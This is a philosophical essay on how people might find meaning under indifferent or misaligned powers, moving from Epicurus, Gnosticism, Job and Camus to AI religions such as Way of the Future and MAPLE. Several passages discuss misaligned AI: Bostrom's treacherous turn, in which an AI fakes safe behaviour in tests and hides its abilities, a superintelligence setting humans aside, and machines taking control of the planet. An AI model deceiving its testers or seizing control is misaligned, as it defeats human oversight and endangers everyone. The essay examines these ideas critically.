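The Greek philosopher Epicurus (341–271 BCE) thought that people who tried to please the gods had misunderstood them. In the *Letter to Menoeceus*, he insists that gods exist and are blessed and immortal, but denies that they send great evils to the wicked and blessings to the good. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that governing the world would spoil their tranquillity with anger, favouritism and worry.

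Epicurus concluded that people have no reason to fear the gods or flatter them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus*, he wanted people to seek pleasure, by which he meant tranquillity, by limiting their desires and losing their fear of the gods and of death. He lived this way with his friends in a garden at Athens. At the end of his letter to Menoeceus, he promises him that he can live like a god among men, so the gods still serve as examples of a contented life.

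This is advice about how to be happy, and Epicurus didn't claim that such a life would be significant in any larger sense. It also assumes that the gods leave people alone, so a Babylonian who believed that Enlil intervened in human affairs would have been unwise to follow it.

### A purpose that does not include humans

A God who didn't care about people might still give them something to live for. In *What If God Is Just Not That Into You?*, Mulgan argues that the universe may have a purpose to which humans are irrelevant. He uses arguments from both sides of the debate about God. A universe friendly to life may be evidence of a creator, but it doesn't show that the creator cares about humans. And while suffering may be evidence against a benevolent God, it isn't evidence against one who is interested in something else.

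A Christian who accepted this view would lose her relationship with God, but Mulgan thinks she would still have resources that an atheist lacks. She would have a new reason to study cosmology, because it might reveal what the universe is for. She could admire God, and perhaps worship him, even though he took no notice. If she found out what he valued, she could give it more weight in her own life. For example, if God made the universe because he values complex things that arise from simple mathematical laws, she would have more reason to prefer ordered, imaginative work to frivolous pleasures.

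A Christian reviewer of Mulgan's *Purpose in the Universe*, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to one of Mulgan's reasons for thinking that humans don't matter to God, namely their limited abilities. A more capable finite being is always possible, so the same reasoning would show that no creature could matter. The reviewer also thinks Mulgan looks only at people's present condition and ignores the Christian hope that they will become more like God. Mulgan admits that he hasn't yet converted anyone to his position, but he can answer the first objection by relying on the evidence of suffering instead. The second objection depends on an afterlife, which he doubts.

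Mulgan's God is indifferent to people but morally perfect, so God's purpose is worth sharing. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips could be just as indifferent, but nobody would have reason to admire its goal. In *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press), Mulgan considers a harder case. A superintelligence built to be friendly might study the universe, discover a real purpose that had nothing to do with humans, and reluctantly set them aside to pursue it. The AI would then be misaligned but right about what mattered most. On Mulgan's view, people could find meaning in sharing its values, but they would first need a way to tell that it was not mistaken.

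### Escape from an ignorant maker

Some religious groups in the Roman Empire, now called Gnostics by scholars, believed that the maker of this world was neither good nor supreme. In *The Secret Book of John*, probably written in the second century, a divine being called Wisdom produces a child without her partner's consent. The child, Yaldabaoth, makes a world of his own and announces that he is a jealous God and that there is no other. The book points out that if there were no other god, he would have nobody to be jealous of.

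Yaldabaoth and his helpers then make Adam, who can't move. Higher powers trick Yaldabaoth into breathing into Adam the power he took from his mother, and Adam becomes more intelligent than the beings who made him. People therefore carry something from a higher world that their maker doesn't understand. They can escape him by learning where they really come from.

A Gnostic finds meaning in this knowledge and in her eventual return to the higher God. She can despise the ruler of the world without despairing, because she thinks a better God exists above him. If she stopped believing in that God, she would still think the world was a prison but would have nowhere to escape to.

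### Accusing God and continuing to pray

In the Bible, Job can appeal only to the God who allowed his suffering. God lets an accuser in the heavenly court take Job's wealth, kill his ten children and cover him in sores, to test whether Job serves God only for the rewards. Job's friends tell him he must have sinned. Job denies it and demands an answer from God, who speaks at length about creation and never mentions the test. But God then rebukes the friends and says that Job, unlike them, has spoken rightly about him.

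Elie Wiesel, who survived Auschwitz as a boy, said he had seen three learned Jews put God on trial there. They found God guilty and then said their evening prayers. Wiesel's play *The Trial of God* (1979) moves the trial to a village in 1649, where a pogrom has killed all the Jews except an innkeeper, Berish, and his daughter. Berish prosecutes, and the only person willing to defend God is a stranger who turns out to be Satan. When another mob approaches, Berish refuses to save himself by becoming a Christian and intends to die as a Jew, still accusing God.

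The Jewish theologian David Blumenthal compared God to an abusive parent in *Facing the Abusing God* (1993). He drew on the experience of Holocaust survivors and of adults whose parents had abused them to argue that God is sometimes abusive. He wanted believers to say so in their prayers, and he adapted a traditional confession of sin so that it also accuses God of sinning against his people.

For these writers, a believer can live meaningfully by telling the truth about what God has done and staying loyal to her people. They assume that God can hear accusations and is bound by justice. Jews who accuse God often appeal to the covenant, in which he made promises to them. One might object that a good friend would tell the victim of an abusive parent to leave, not to keep protesting to the parent. Blumenthal could reply that nobody can leave God, and that a victim who can't get away is better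 off protesting than pretending that the abuse is love.

### Camus and revolt

Albert Camus recommended defiance without prayer. In *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942), he retells the Greek story of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemn to push a rock up a hill forever, though it rolls back down each time. Camus was most interested in Sisyphus's walk back down, when he fully understands his fate and scorns the gods who imposed it. Camus concludes that we must imagine him happy.

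In *The Rebel* (1951), Camus considers a slave who refuses an order. The slave is saying that his master has gone too far, and Camus thinks he is defending something he shares with other people. Revolt therefore gives the slave a reason to stand by others, which Sisyphus, who is alone, doesn't have.

Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that Camus's attitude was romantic and slightly self-pitying. If nothing matters, he wrote, then that doesn't matter either, and people might as well approach their lives with irony. This is a good reply to someone who defies an empty universe, but it works less well against the slave, because his master really is wronging him.

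### Which responses would work under a misaligned AI

The Babylonian gods needed their workers, and for a while an AI might too. If it still relied on people to run its power stations, they could go on strike, but they would lose this leverage once it had enough robots. They would also have no Enki to warn them, unless a second powerful AI took their side. And they would have little hope of tricking the AI the way the higher powers tricked Yaldabaoth, who knew less than the people he made.

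Epicurus's way of life would partly suit a town in AI custody. The residents could want little, enjoy their gardens and spend time with their friends. But they couldn't treat the AI as he treated the gods. It would control their food and their future, so they would have to pay attention to it at least some of the time.

The residents could accuse the AI as Job accused God, but Job expected God to care about justice. An AI that had promised nothing and had no interest in justice would give them no reason to expect a fair hearing. They might still keep a record of what it had done, so that their children would not grow up thinking their parents had chosen to live this way. The record would be worth keeping even if the AI never read it.

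Camus's revolt depends least on the ruler, since Sisyphus doesn't need the gods to listen, care or even exist. But he can revolt only if his mind remains his own. The American philosopher Richard Taylor imagined in 1970 that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and gave him a strong desire to roll stones. He would then enjoy his punishment and have nothing to scorn. An AI that could reshape people's desires could end their revolt in the same way.

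### Images of God and health

Believers' mental health seems to be connected with what they think God is like. *Beliefs About God and Mental Health Among American Adults* (Silton et al., 2014) used a national survey of 1,426 people to study general anxiety, social anxiety, paranoia, obsession and compulsion. People who believed in a punitive God reported more symptoms in four of these five categories, while people who believed in a benevolent God reported fewer symptoms in four. The analysis controlled for how religious people were and how strongly they believed in God. Belief in a distant, uninvolved God had no significant connection with any of the symptoms, which is roughly what Epicurus would have predicted.

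This was a single survey, so anxiety may cause a harsh image of God rather than result from it, or both may come from something else, such as growing up with a violent father.

In *Religious Struggle as a Predictor of Mortality Among Medically Ill Elderly Patients* (2001), Kenneth Pargament and his colleagues asked 596 patients aged 55 or over in two North Carolina hospitals about religious struggle, such as feeling that God was punishing them or had abandoned them. They then checked who had died within two years. Patients with more religious struggle were more likely to die, even after the researchers allowed for age, physical health, mental health and other differences (risk ratio 1.06, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.11). The risk ratio was 1.28 for patients who wondered whether God had abandoned them and 1.22 for those who questioned God's love.

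Because patients answered the questions first, the deaths could not have influenced the answers. But patients who could feel themselves getting worse may have been more likely to think God had left them, and the health measures may not have captured how ill they were. The main effect was also small, and its confidence interval came close to 1, the value for no effect. The study gives hospital chaplains a reason to take such feelings seriously, but it doesn't prove that the feelings shorten lives.

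Neither study measured meaning, which a life can have without comfort. But the results depended on whether people thought a higher power was for or against them, which suggests that belief in such a power is not comforting by itself.

### Whether a power's goodness could be known

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith recalls that the Christian writer C. S. Lewis worried after his wife's death that God existed and was evil. The British philosopher Stephen Law turned this possibility into an argument in *The Evil-God Challenge* (2010), asking why it should be more reasonable to believe in a perfectly good God than in an equally powerful god who is perfectly evil.

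1. Many arguments for God, such as those from the order of the universe, support an evil creator as well as a good one.
2. Nearly everyone thinks the world contains too much love, beauty and laughter for an evil god to have made it.
3. The world also contains a great deal of suffering, which seems to be similar evidence against a good God.
4. Believers can explain the suffering, but similar explanations would excuse an evil god for the good.
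5. So unless believers can find a relevant difference, a good God is not much more likely than an evil one.

The reversed explanations in the fourth step are easy to invent. An evil god might give people free will because cruelty is worse when they choose it. He might give them children to love so that they would have more to lose, and good health in youth so that they would resent growing old. Hick explains suffering as a way to build character, and the reversed version explains happiness as a way to deepen despair.

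Some critics reply that an evil god is impossible. If evil is only the absence of good, as Aquinas thought, nothing could be perfectly evil. Or perhaps an all-knowing being would know what was good and therefore want to do it. Law answers that people can reject an evil god without such arguments, because they can see how much good there is in the world. Believers then have to explain why the suffering doesn't count just as heavily against a good God. They can also appeal to religious experience or scripture, but an evil god could fake both.

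Sceptical theists hold that humans know too little about God's reasons to conclude that an evil is pointless just because it seems so. A beginner watching a grandmaster sacrifice her queen can't tell whether the move is a blunder, and on their view the gap between God's understanding and ours is much larger.

This protects belief in God from the argument from evil, but it creates other problems, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in an article for IEET, a technology think tank. If God may have unknown reasons to permit anything, he may also have unknown reasons to lie in scripture, as Law and Erik Wielenberg have argued. And if you found a child tied to a tree, bleeding and crying, you could not be sure you should help, because there might be some hidden good in the suffering.

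Sceptical theists can answer the second problem by saying that people should act on the reasons they can see, so you should untie the child even if God has some reason not to. The first problem is harder, because a believer who trusts God's promises has to think God has no good reason to break them. Sceptical theism also fails to answer Law's argument, since an evil god could have unknown reasons for allowing happiness.

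### An AI that only seems friendly

Danaher thinks people who fear superintelligence face a similar difficulty. Nick Bostrom has argued that testing an AI in a closed environment might not show whether it was safe. A clever AI with dangerous goals could behave well, or hide some of its abilities, until it was strong enough to pursue those goals, a change Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Sceptical theists argue similarly that an evil may seem pointless without being so.

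Danaher draws two possible conclusions from Bostrom's reasoning. Either it is too sceptical to accept, because it would prevent us from learning anything about an AI by watching it, or it is right, and people should be much more suspicious of AI research and seriously consider stopping it. Danaher suggested that IBM's Watson might already be hiding its abilities, but withdrew this after Kaj Sotala objected that people knew a good deal about how such systems worked. He still doubted that anyone would recognise the moment when an AI first thought of deceiving its makers.

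People don't have to choose between trusting every test and trusting none. How much a test shows depends on how likely a dangerous AI would be to pass it. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be friendly or dangerous. A friendly AI always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes with probability *p*. After a pass, the probability that the AI is friendly is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*p*) = 1 / (1 + *p*).

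If a dangerous AI could always avoid detection by faking, *p* is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. If it would be caught three times out of four, *p* is 0.25 and the probability rises to 0.8. Researchers may be able to make *p* smaller by inspecting an AI's internal workings, which nobody can do with God.

The residents of a town in AI custody would be in a different position from these researchers. The AI would already have all the power it needed, so it would have less reason to pretend. If it kept treating people well, they could reasonably conclude that it had some motive for keeping them alive and comfortable. But even after a hundred years of good treatment, they could not tell whether that motive was concern for them or a long experiment.

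### Trust and reverence

Carlsmith uses the term "deep atheism" for a mistrust that goes beyond disbelief in God. An ordinary atheist may still trust nature or expect any sufficiently intelligent being to be good, but a deep atheist does neither. Carlsmith finds this attitude in Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks that nature is indifferent to suffering and that intelligence is a tool for pursuing whatever goals a mind already has.

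Carlsmith argues that if a good God made everything, people can trust that whatever happens has some good behind it, even when they can't see it. Without God, something could still be good, but people need evidence before they assume so, and this includes an AI. Some philosophers believe that a mind clever enough to understand morality would want to follow it, as Mulgan's superintelligence might. Carlsmith thinks this is probably wrong, though he wants people to stay open to it. He adds that a deep atheist can still trust particular people or institutions that have earned it, and that constant vigilance is tiring and has other drawbacks.

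In the last essay of the same series, Carlsmith separates trust from reverence, love and loyalty. Trusting something roughly means counting on it to turn out well. A father may love his five-year-old son without trusting him with the family's money, and a climber may find a mountain beautiful although it could kill her. Carlsmith contrasts the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft with the astronomer Carl Sagan. Both thought humans lived in a vast universe indifferent to them, but Lovecraft responded with horror and Sagan with wonder.

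Carlsmith would not revere cancer or genocide, and he thinks some things deserve only to be fought. One of his examples comes from Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, in which Prior Walter, a man with AIDS, goes to heaven and finds that God has abandoned it. The angels tell Prior that death would be a mercy. He says that people should sue God if he ever comes back. Then he asks for more life and returns to earth because it is his home, even though he will still be ill there.

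Someone living under a misaligned AI could likewise distrust it completely and still love her neighbours, look at the stars with wonder and refuse to give up on the world. She might even find the AI's mathematics beautiful without thinking that the AI deserved her obedience. Carlsmith also says that people are part of the universe they are judging and can make it better by choosing well, though under the AI she could do this only in small matters.

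## Religions and theologies that treat AI as a god

Carlsmith thinks that an AI, however intelligent, would have to earn people's trust. A few religious groups have welcomed AI more readily. Some want to worship a future superintelligence because they expect it to rule. Others think advanced civilisations could become gods, or already have. Still others revere today's chatbots because of the chatbots' replies to them. A Buddhist monastery in Vermont hopes to make an AI wise enough to restrain other AIs.

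### Way of the Future

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, registered a non-profit religious corporation in California called Way of the Future. According to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, he was the first to file papers for a church that promoted AI as God. Its mission was to help bring about "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping it. Solon (2017) reported in the Guardian that few people noticed until Wired's Backchannel found the state filings in September 2017. By then Levandowski was at the centre of a legal battle between Uber and Waymo, Google's self-driving car company.

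He explained the church in an interview for *Inside the First Church of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2017). He didn't expect the AI to make lightning or cause hurricanes, but he thought "god" was the only sensible word for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He wanted a peaceful "Transition", his term for the point at which control of the planet would pass from people to machines.

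1. AI will become far more intelligent than people and will then take charge, as people took charge of other animals.
2. Nobody can prevent this.
3. How the AI treats people will depend partly on how they raise it and how they behave towards it.
4. So people should help it and worship it.

The third step makes the second doubtful. If engineers can shape an AI's character while they build it, they can also build it more slowly, keep an off switch, or choose not to build it. Levandowski could reply that a competitor would build it instead. That would explain why one company can't prevent the Transition, but not why governments acting together couldn't.

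Levandowski asked whether people would rather be pets or livestock. He pointed out that pets get food, grooming and medical care, but that nobody wants to keep an animal that bites. This is a prudent reason to behave well, but it doesn't make the AI worthy of worship. Good behaviour also isn't very reliable protection, since pets are safe mainly because their owners are fond of them, and people eat many docile animals.

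He hoped the machine would treat people better than pets. He told Harris he would love it to see them as its "beloved elders" and to think they should still have rights even though it was in charge. He also expected it to favour those who had helped it to power. But once in power, it would already have everything its helpers could give, so it would reward them only if it was grateful or had some other reason to look after them.

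Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020 and gave its funds, about $175,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation. Earlier that year he had pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. In November 2023 he told Bloomberg that he had revived Way of the Future. According to Slashdot's *Anthony Levandowski Reboots Church of AI*, he claimed "a couple thousand people" were coming together to build a spiritual connection between humans and AI. He also described a more modest aim of helping people, such as those in rural America, understand AI and influence how companies build it.

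### Gods that people might build or become

The Turing Church, founded by the Italian physicist and futurist Giulio Prisco, aims to create God with the help of technology, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF. It has a Discord server, a Facebook page and a newsletter rather than a church building. Prisco thinks that people will spread through space, where they may meet gods, build them or become gods themselves, and that science may one day let them bring back the dead. He also suggests that God is emerging from the universe's advanced civilisations and may be able to act at any time, including now.

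Lincoln Cannon, an American philosopher who helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006, has a more developed theology. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and Latter-day Saints traditionally believe that people can become like God. Cannon combines the two in his New God Argument.

1. Humanity will not die out before its descendants acquire superhuman powers.
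2. A civilisation with such powers would probably destroy itself unless it was more compassionate than ours.
3. Superhuman civilisations that survived would probably create many worlds like ours.
4. If they did, our world is probably one of those they created.
5. So a civilisation more powerful and more compassionate than ours probably created our world.

Cannon treats the first step as a matter of faith. The second step matters most to anyone who wants to trust this creator, and it is weak. A civilisation might avoid destroying itself because one ruler had disarmed everyone else. Even if its members were kind to one another, they might not be kind to the worlds they created, much as people who love their families may still eat factory-farmed meat.

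In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom suggested that the universe may already contain a "cosmic host", meaning powers whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. These might be alien civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or a supernatural being. He argued that people may have moral and prudential reasons to build AI that respects the host's norms, and that humility would suit humanity's low position. Cannon interprets the cosmic host as God.

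But Bostrom defines the host by its influence, and a host could be influential without being good. Cannon therefore still needs the second step of his argument before he can recommend worship. If that step is right, dependence on his God is easier to accept than dependence on the God of classical theism, because people depend on his God only for now and God wants them to grow into equals. Kahane's complaint about permanent subordination would not apply, and people would relate to God more as children relate to their parents.

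### Devotion to chatbots

Other people regard the AI systems they already use as divine. Robotheism, a small movement that exists mostly online, teaches that AI is God. Some communities worship chatbots, according to Ritter's article on the research of Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies the relationship between religion and AI.

Singler thinks chatbots can help start new religious movements without anyone intending it, according to the Digital Society Initiative's *Thanks to AI, God fits right in your pocket*. The "spiral" groups seem to be an example. In the spring of 2025, people who had spent long hours with ChatGPT and similar systems began posting mystical messages about awakening, recursion and spirals. Adele Lopez collected cases in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay she published on the forum LessWrong that September. Typically, a chatbot adopted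 a persona with a name and a spiritual message, and the user came to believe it was conscious. Some users then posted prompts, which they called seeds, so that strangers could produce a similar persona in their own chatbots.

When many chatbots give a user the same message, it is probably because they learned from similar text and responded to similar prompts, but the user may take it as confirmation. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, they usually drifted towards gratitude and spiritual themes, even without a believer leading the conversation.

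Nobody has a reliable count of these groups' followers. Online posts are a poor guide because some are jokes, one person can run several accounts, and some believers may never post. There is some evidence of harm. In May 2025, people told Rolling Stone about husbands, wives and friends who had become convinced that ChatGPT had given them a divine mission, and who had drifted away from their families. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 of its about 800 million users. But the estimate covers signs of illness from any cause, and doesn't show how many of these people worshipped a chatbot or whether using one had made them worse.

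People who treat an AI as a god depend on something a company can withdraw. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A user who saw the model as a god would have had to ask OpenAI to bring it back.

### MAPLE

The Monastic Academy for the Preservation of Life on Earth (MAPLE) is a monastery in northern Vermont whose founder, Soryu Forall, trained in Zen Buddhism. It doesn't revere any existing AI. About two dozen people lived there when a journalist visited for The Atlantic's *The Monk Who Thinks the World Is Ending* (2023). Forall told the residents that there was no reason to think a superintelligence wouldn't treat people "like cattle in factory farms".

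Levandowski had made a similar comparison and concluded that people should behave well, whereas Forall concluded that somebody had to make the AI good. He wanted people to build an AI that follows a spiritual path and persuades other AI systems not to harm anyone, which he called an "AI guru" and an "AI god". He thought the world should spend about $50 trillion, half its economic output, on the project. He also wanted to get more people to follow the Buddha's path and to influence technology through the people who make it. Roughly 50 people from the technology industry had attended retreats there, and he hosted researchers and developers, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Apple.

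In an announcement of a national tour, Monastic Academy (2026) described the monastery's mission as spreading wisdom and compassion through new technologies so that all beings can walk the path to enlightenment.

The New Yorker published a less flattering report on MAPLE in 2026. According to The Blaze's *Silicon Valley's latest cult is a wake-up call for Christians* (2026), a commentary on that report, former members said the group saw AI programs as group minds, or "cybregores", that feed on human thought. MAPLE hoped to tame them with an enlightened AI that drew on the collective consciousness of its own community. The monastery allegedly recorded members' conversations and activities and fed the recordings into its AI programs. The commentator was not sure the account was entirely accurate.

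In an open letter, *The High Control Dynamics at MAPLE*, a critic accused MAPLE of surveillance, pressure and psychological harm. About half of the letter's quotations come from recordings or writings, and the rest come from the critic's memory. Hundreds of people have spent months or years at the monastery, so a few accounts can't show what most of them experienced. But the allegations resemble the abuses that de Lassus described in Catholic communities. A teacher who says the survival of life on Earth depends on the work also gives his students a strong reason to put up with such treatment.

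### How many people expect a superintelligence

Many people expect a very powerful AI without wanting to worship it. Latzer, Festic and colleagues (2025), in *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,078 Swiss internet users between June and August 2025. Forty-five per cent thought there would one day be general-purpose AI superior to humans in most or almost all areas of life, 28 per cent thought there wouldn't and 27 per cent didn't know. Of those who expected it, 59 per cent thought it would arrive within five years.

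Latzer's team called this artificial general intelligence, though their description comes close to superintelligence. Sixty per cent of respondents thought its effect on humanity would be negative, and only 17 per cent thought it would be positive. Among regular users of generative AI, 49 per cent expected a negative effect, compared with 71 per cent of everyone else.

Latzer and colleagues used the same survey to look for signs of what they call a digital everyday religion. They asked about each person's favourite digital services, which could include YouTube and WhatsApp as well as chatbots. Twenty-three per cent sometimes felt that a higher, inexplicable authority controlled the suggestions they received, down from 30 per cent in 2023. Fifteen per cent said the services gave them peace of mind when they had problems, and 8 per cent said the services helped them understand their purpose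 in life.

Latzer's team describe this religion as implicit, since users may not think of their habits as religious. Evidence for an implicit religion is easy to find, because ordinary behaviour can count. Someone who checks her messages first thing in the morning and last thing at night counts as using them ritually, and a person who suspects that a higher authority picks her videos may only mean a company's algorithm. The 8 per cent who find help with their purpose in life are more relevant here, but a meditation app or a WhatsApp conversation with friends could provide that help without anyone revering the technology.

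### How established religions have answered

The Catholic Church has given the fullest response. *Antiqua et Nova*, a document on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, warns that some people may turn to AI for a fulfilment that only God can give. It calls this idolatry, and adds that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least seem to. Its main argument is that people make AI, train it on human writing and keep it running, so anyone who worships it is worshipping humanity and becomes a slave to human work.

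On 15 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the rights of workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026, title page). In paragraph 110, Leo XIV denies that technical power gives a right to govern, much as Leibniz denied that power makes a ruler just.

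In paragraphs 118 to 122, Leo defends human limits against the hope of engineering them away. In paragraphs 126 and 127, he contrasts trying to become divine through technology with grace, which people can only receive from God. This is close to a direct reply to Cannon, who can answer with the Mormon Transhumanist Association's teaching that scientific knowledge and technological power are among the means God has provided for raising people up. On that view, technology can be a form of grace, much as al-Ghazali thought God feeds people through one another's hands. The real disagreement is about whether people could become gods at all. A Catholic would say they can share in God's life but never become his equals.

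Some Protestants object for a different reason. In 2019 the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm published *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Its signatories deny that anyone should use technology to take over the stewardship of creation, which they believe God entrusted to humans alone. In their view, Levandowski's peaceful handover would break that trust even if the AI were kind, because people have no right to give the planet away.

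Haredi rabbis, who interpret Jewish law strictly, met in Lakewood, New Jersey, in January 2026 and planned a communal fast to protest AI. According to The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI*, they argued that studying the Torah requires *ameilut*, or toil, and that machines cannot replace people in fulfilling God's commandments. Other Haredi groups mocked the attempt to ban AI and said it has kosher uses. The rabbis' argument would hold even if a machine interpreted a passage better than any scholar, since God commanded the scholar to study and not merely to possess the answer. If they are right, an observant Jew living under an AI's control would still have plenty to do, as long as the AI allowed him to study and fulfill the commandments.

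The Catholic ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger criticises the idea of a techno-religion because AI cannot offer a personal relationship with the divine, according to the University of Lucerne's *Belief in the Sacred Super AI* (2026). People who confide in chatbots would probably disagree, and Levandowski counted it as an advantage of his god that people could talk to it and know it was listening. But the relationship believers have in mind also requires someone who loves them, and a chatbot's loving words are poor evidence of love because it can produce them on request.

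### Where followers find meaning

These groups can show what attracts people to the prospect of living under a superintelligence, but they can't show anyone living meaningfully under one, because none exists. Dependence itself seems to attract few people. Levandowski recommended submission mainly as a precaution, and Forall feared what an ordinary superintelligence would do. The users who rely on a chatbot for spiritual guidance come closest to finding meaning in dependence, but even they often have a task, such as spreading the chatbot's message or defending its rights.

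Community matters at MAPLE. In a 2022 letter, *What is MAPLE to me?*, a member described watching guests and residents leave with clearer minds and more courage to serve others. The member hoped the monastery would help replace systems built on greed, but was willing to give it several more years even without that hope. People have found this kind of meaning in monasteries for centuries without an AI god.

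The most distinctive attraction of these religions is the chance to help create the god. Levandowski compared it to raising a gifted child, and Prisco and Forall offer followers a part in the most important project in history. Some AI researchers may feel something similar without being religious. They joke at parties that they are "building God", but The Free Press' *Searching for God in Silicon Valley* reports that nobody means it literally, and that most find their days full because the work is absorbing and seems likely to change the world. The joke can also be good for business. SRF notes that a company whose product sounds godlike will attract investors more easily.

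Meaning of this kind would be hard to find in AI custody. Taylor imagined that people could adopt Gabbo's will as their purpose, but people who live before a superintelligence exists have far more influence over what it becomes. Once it was running the planet, the founders' work would be finished, and their grandchildren would have no part in it. The founders' achievement would also depend on what they had built. If the AI was misaligned, a woman who had devoted her life to preparing for it would have helped take away everyone's control over the future, which is worse than the position of the man who failed to help anyone because his charity embezzled every donation.
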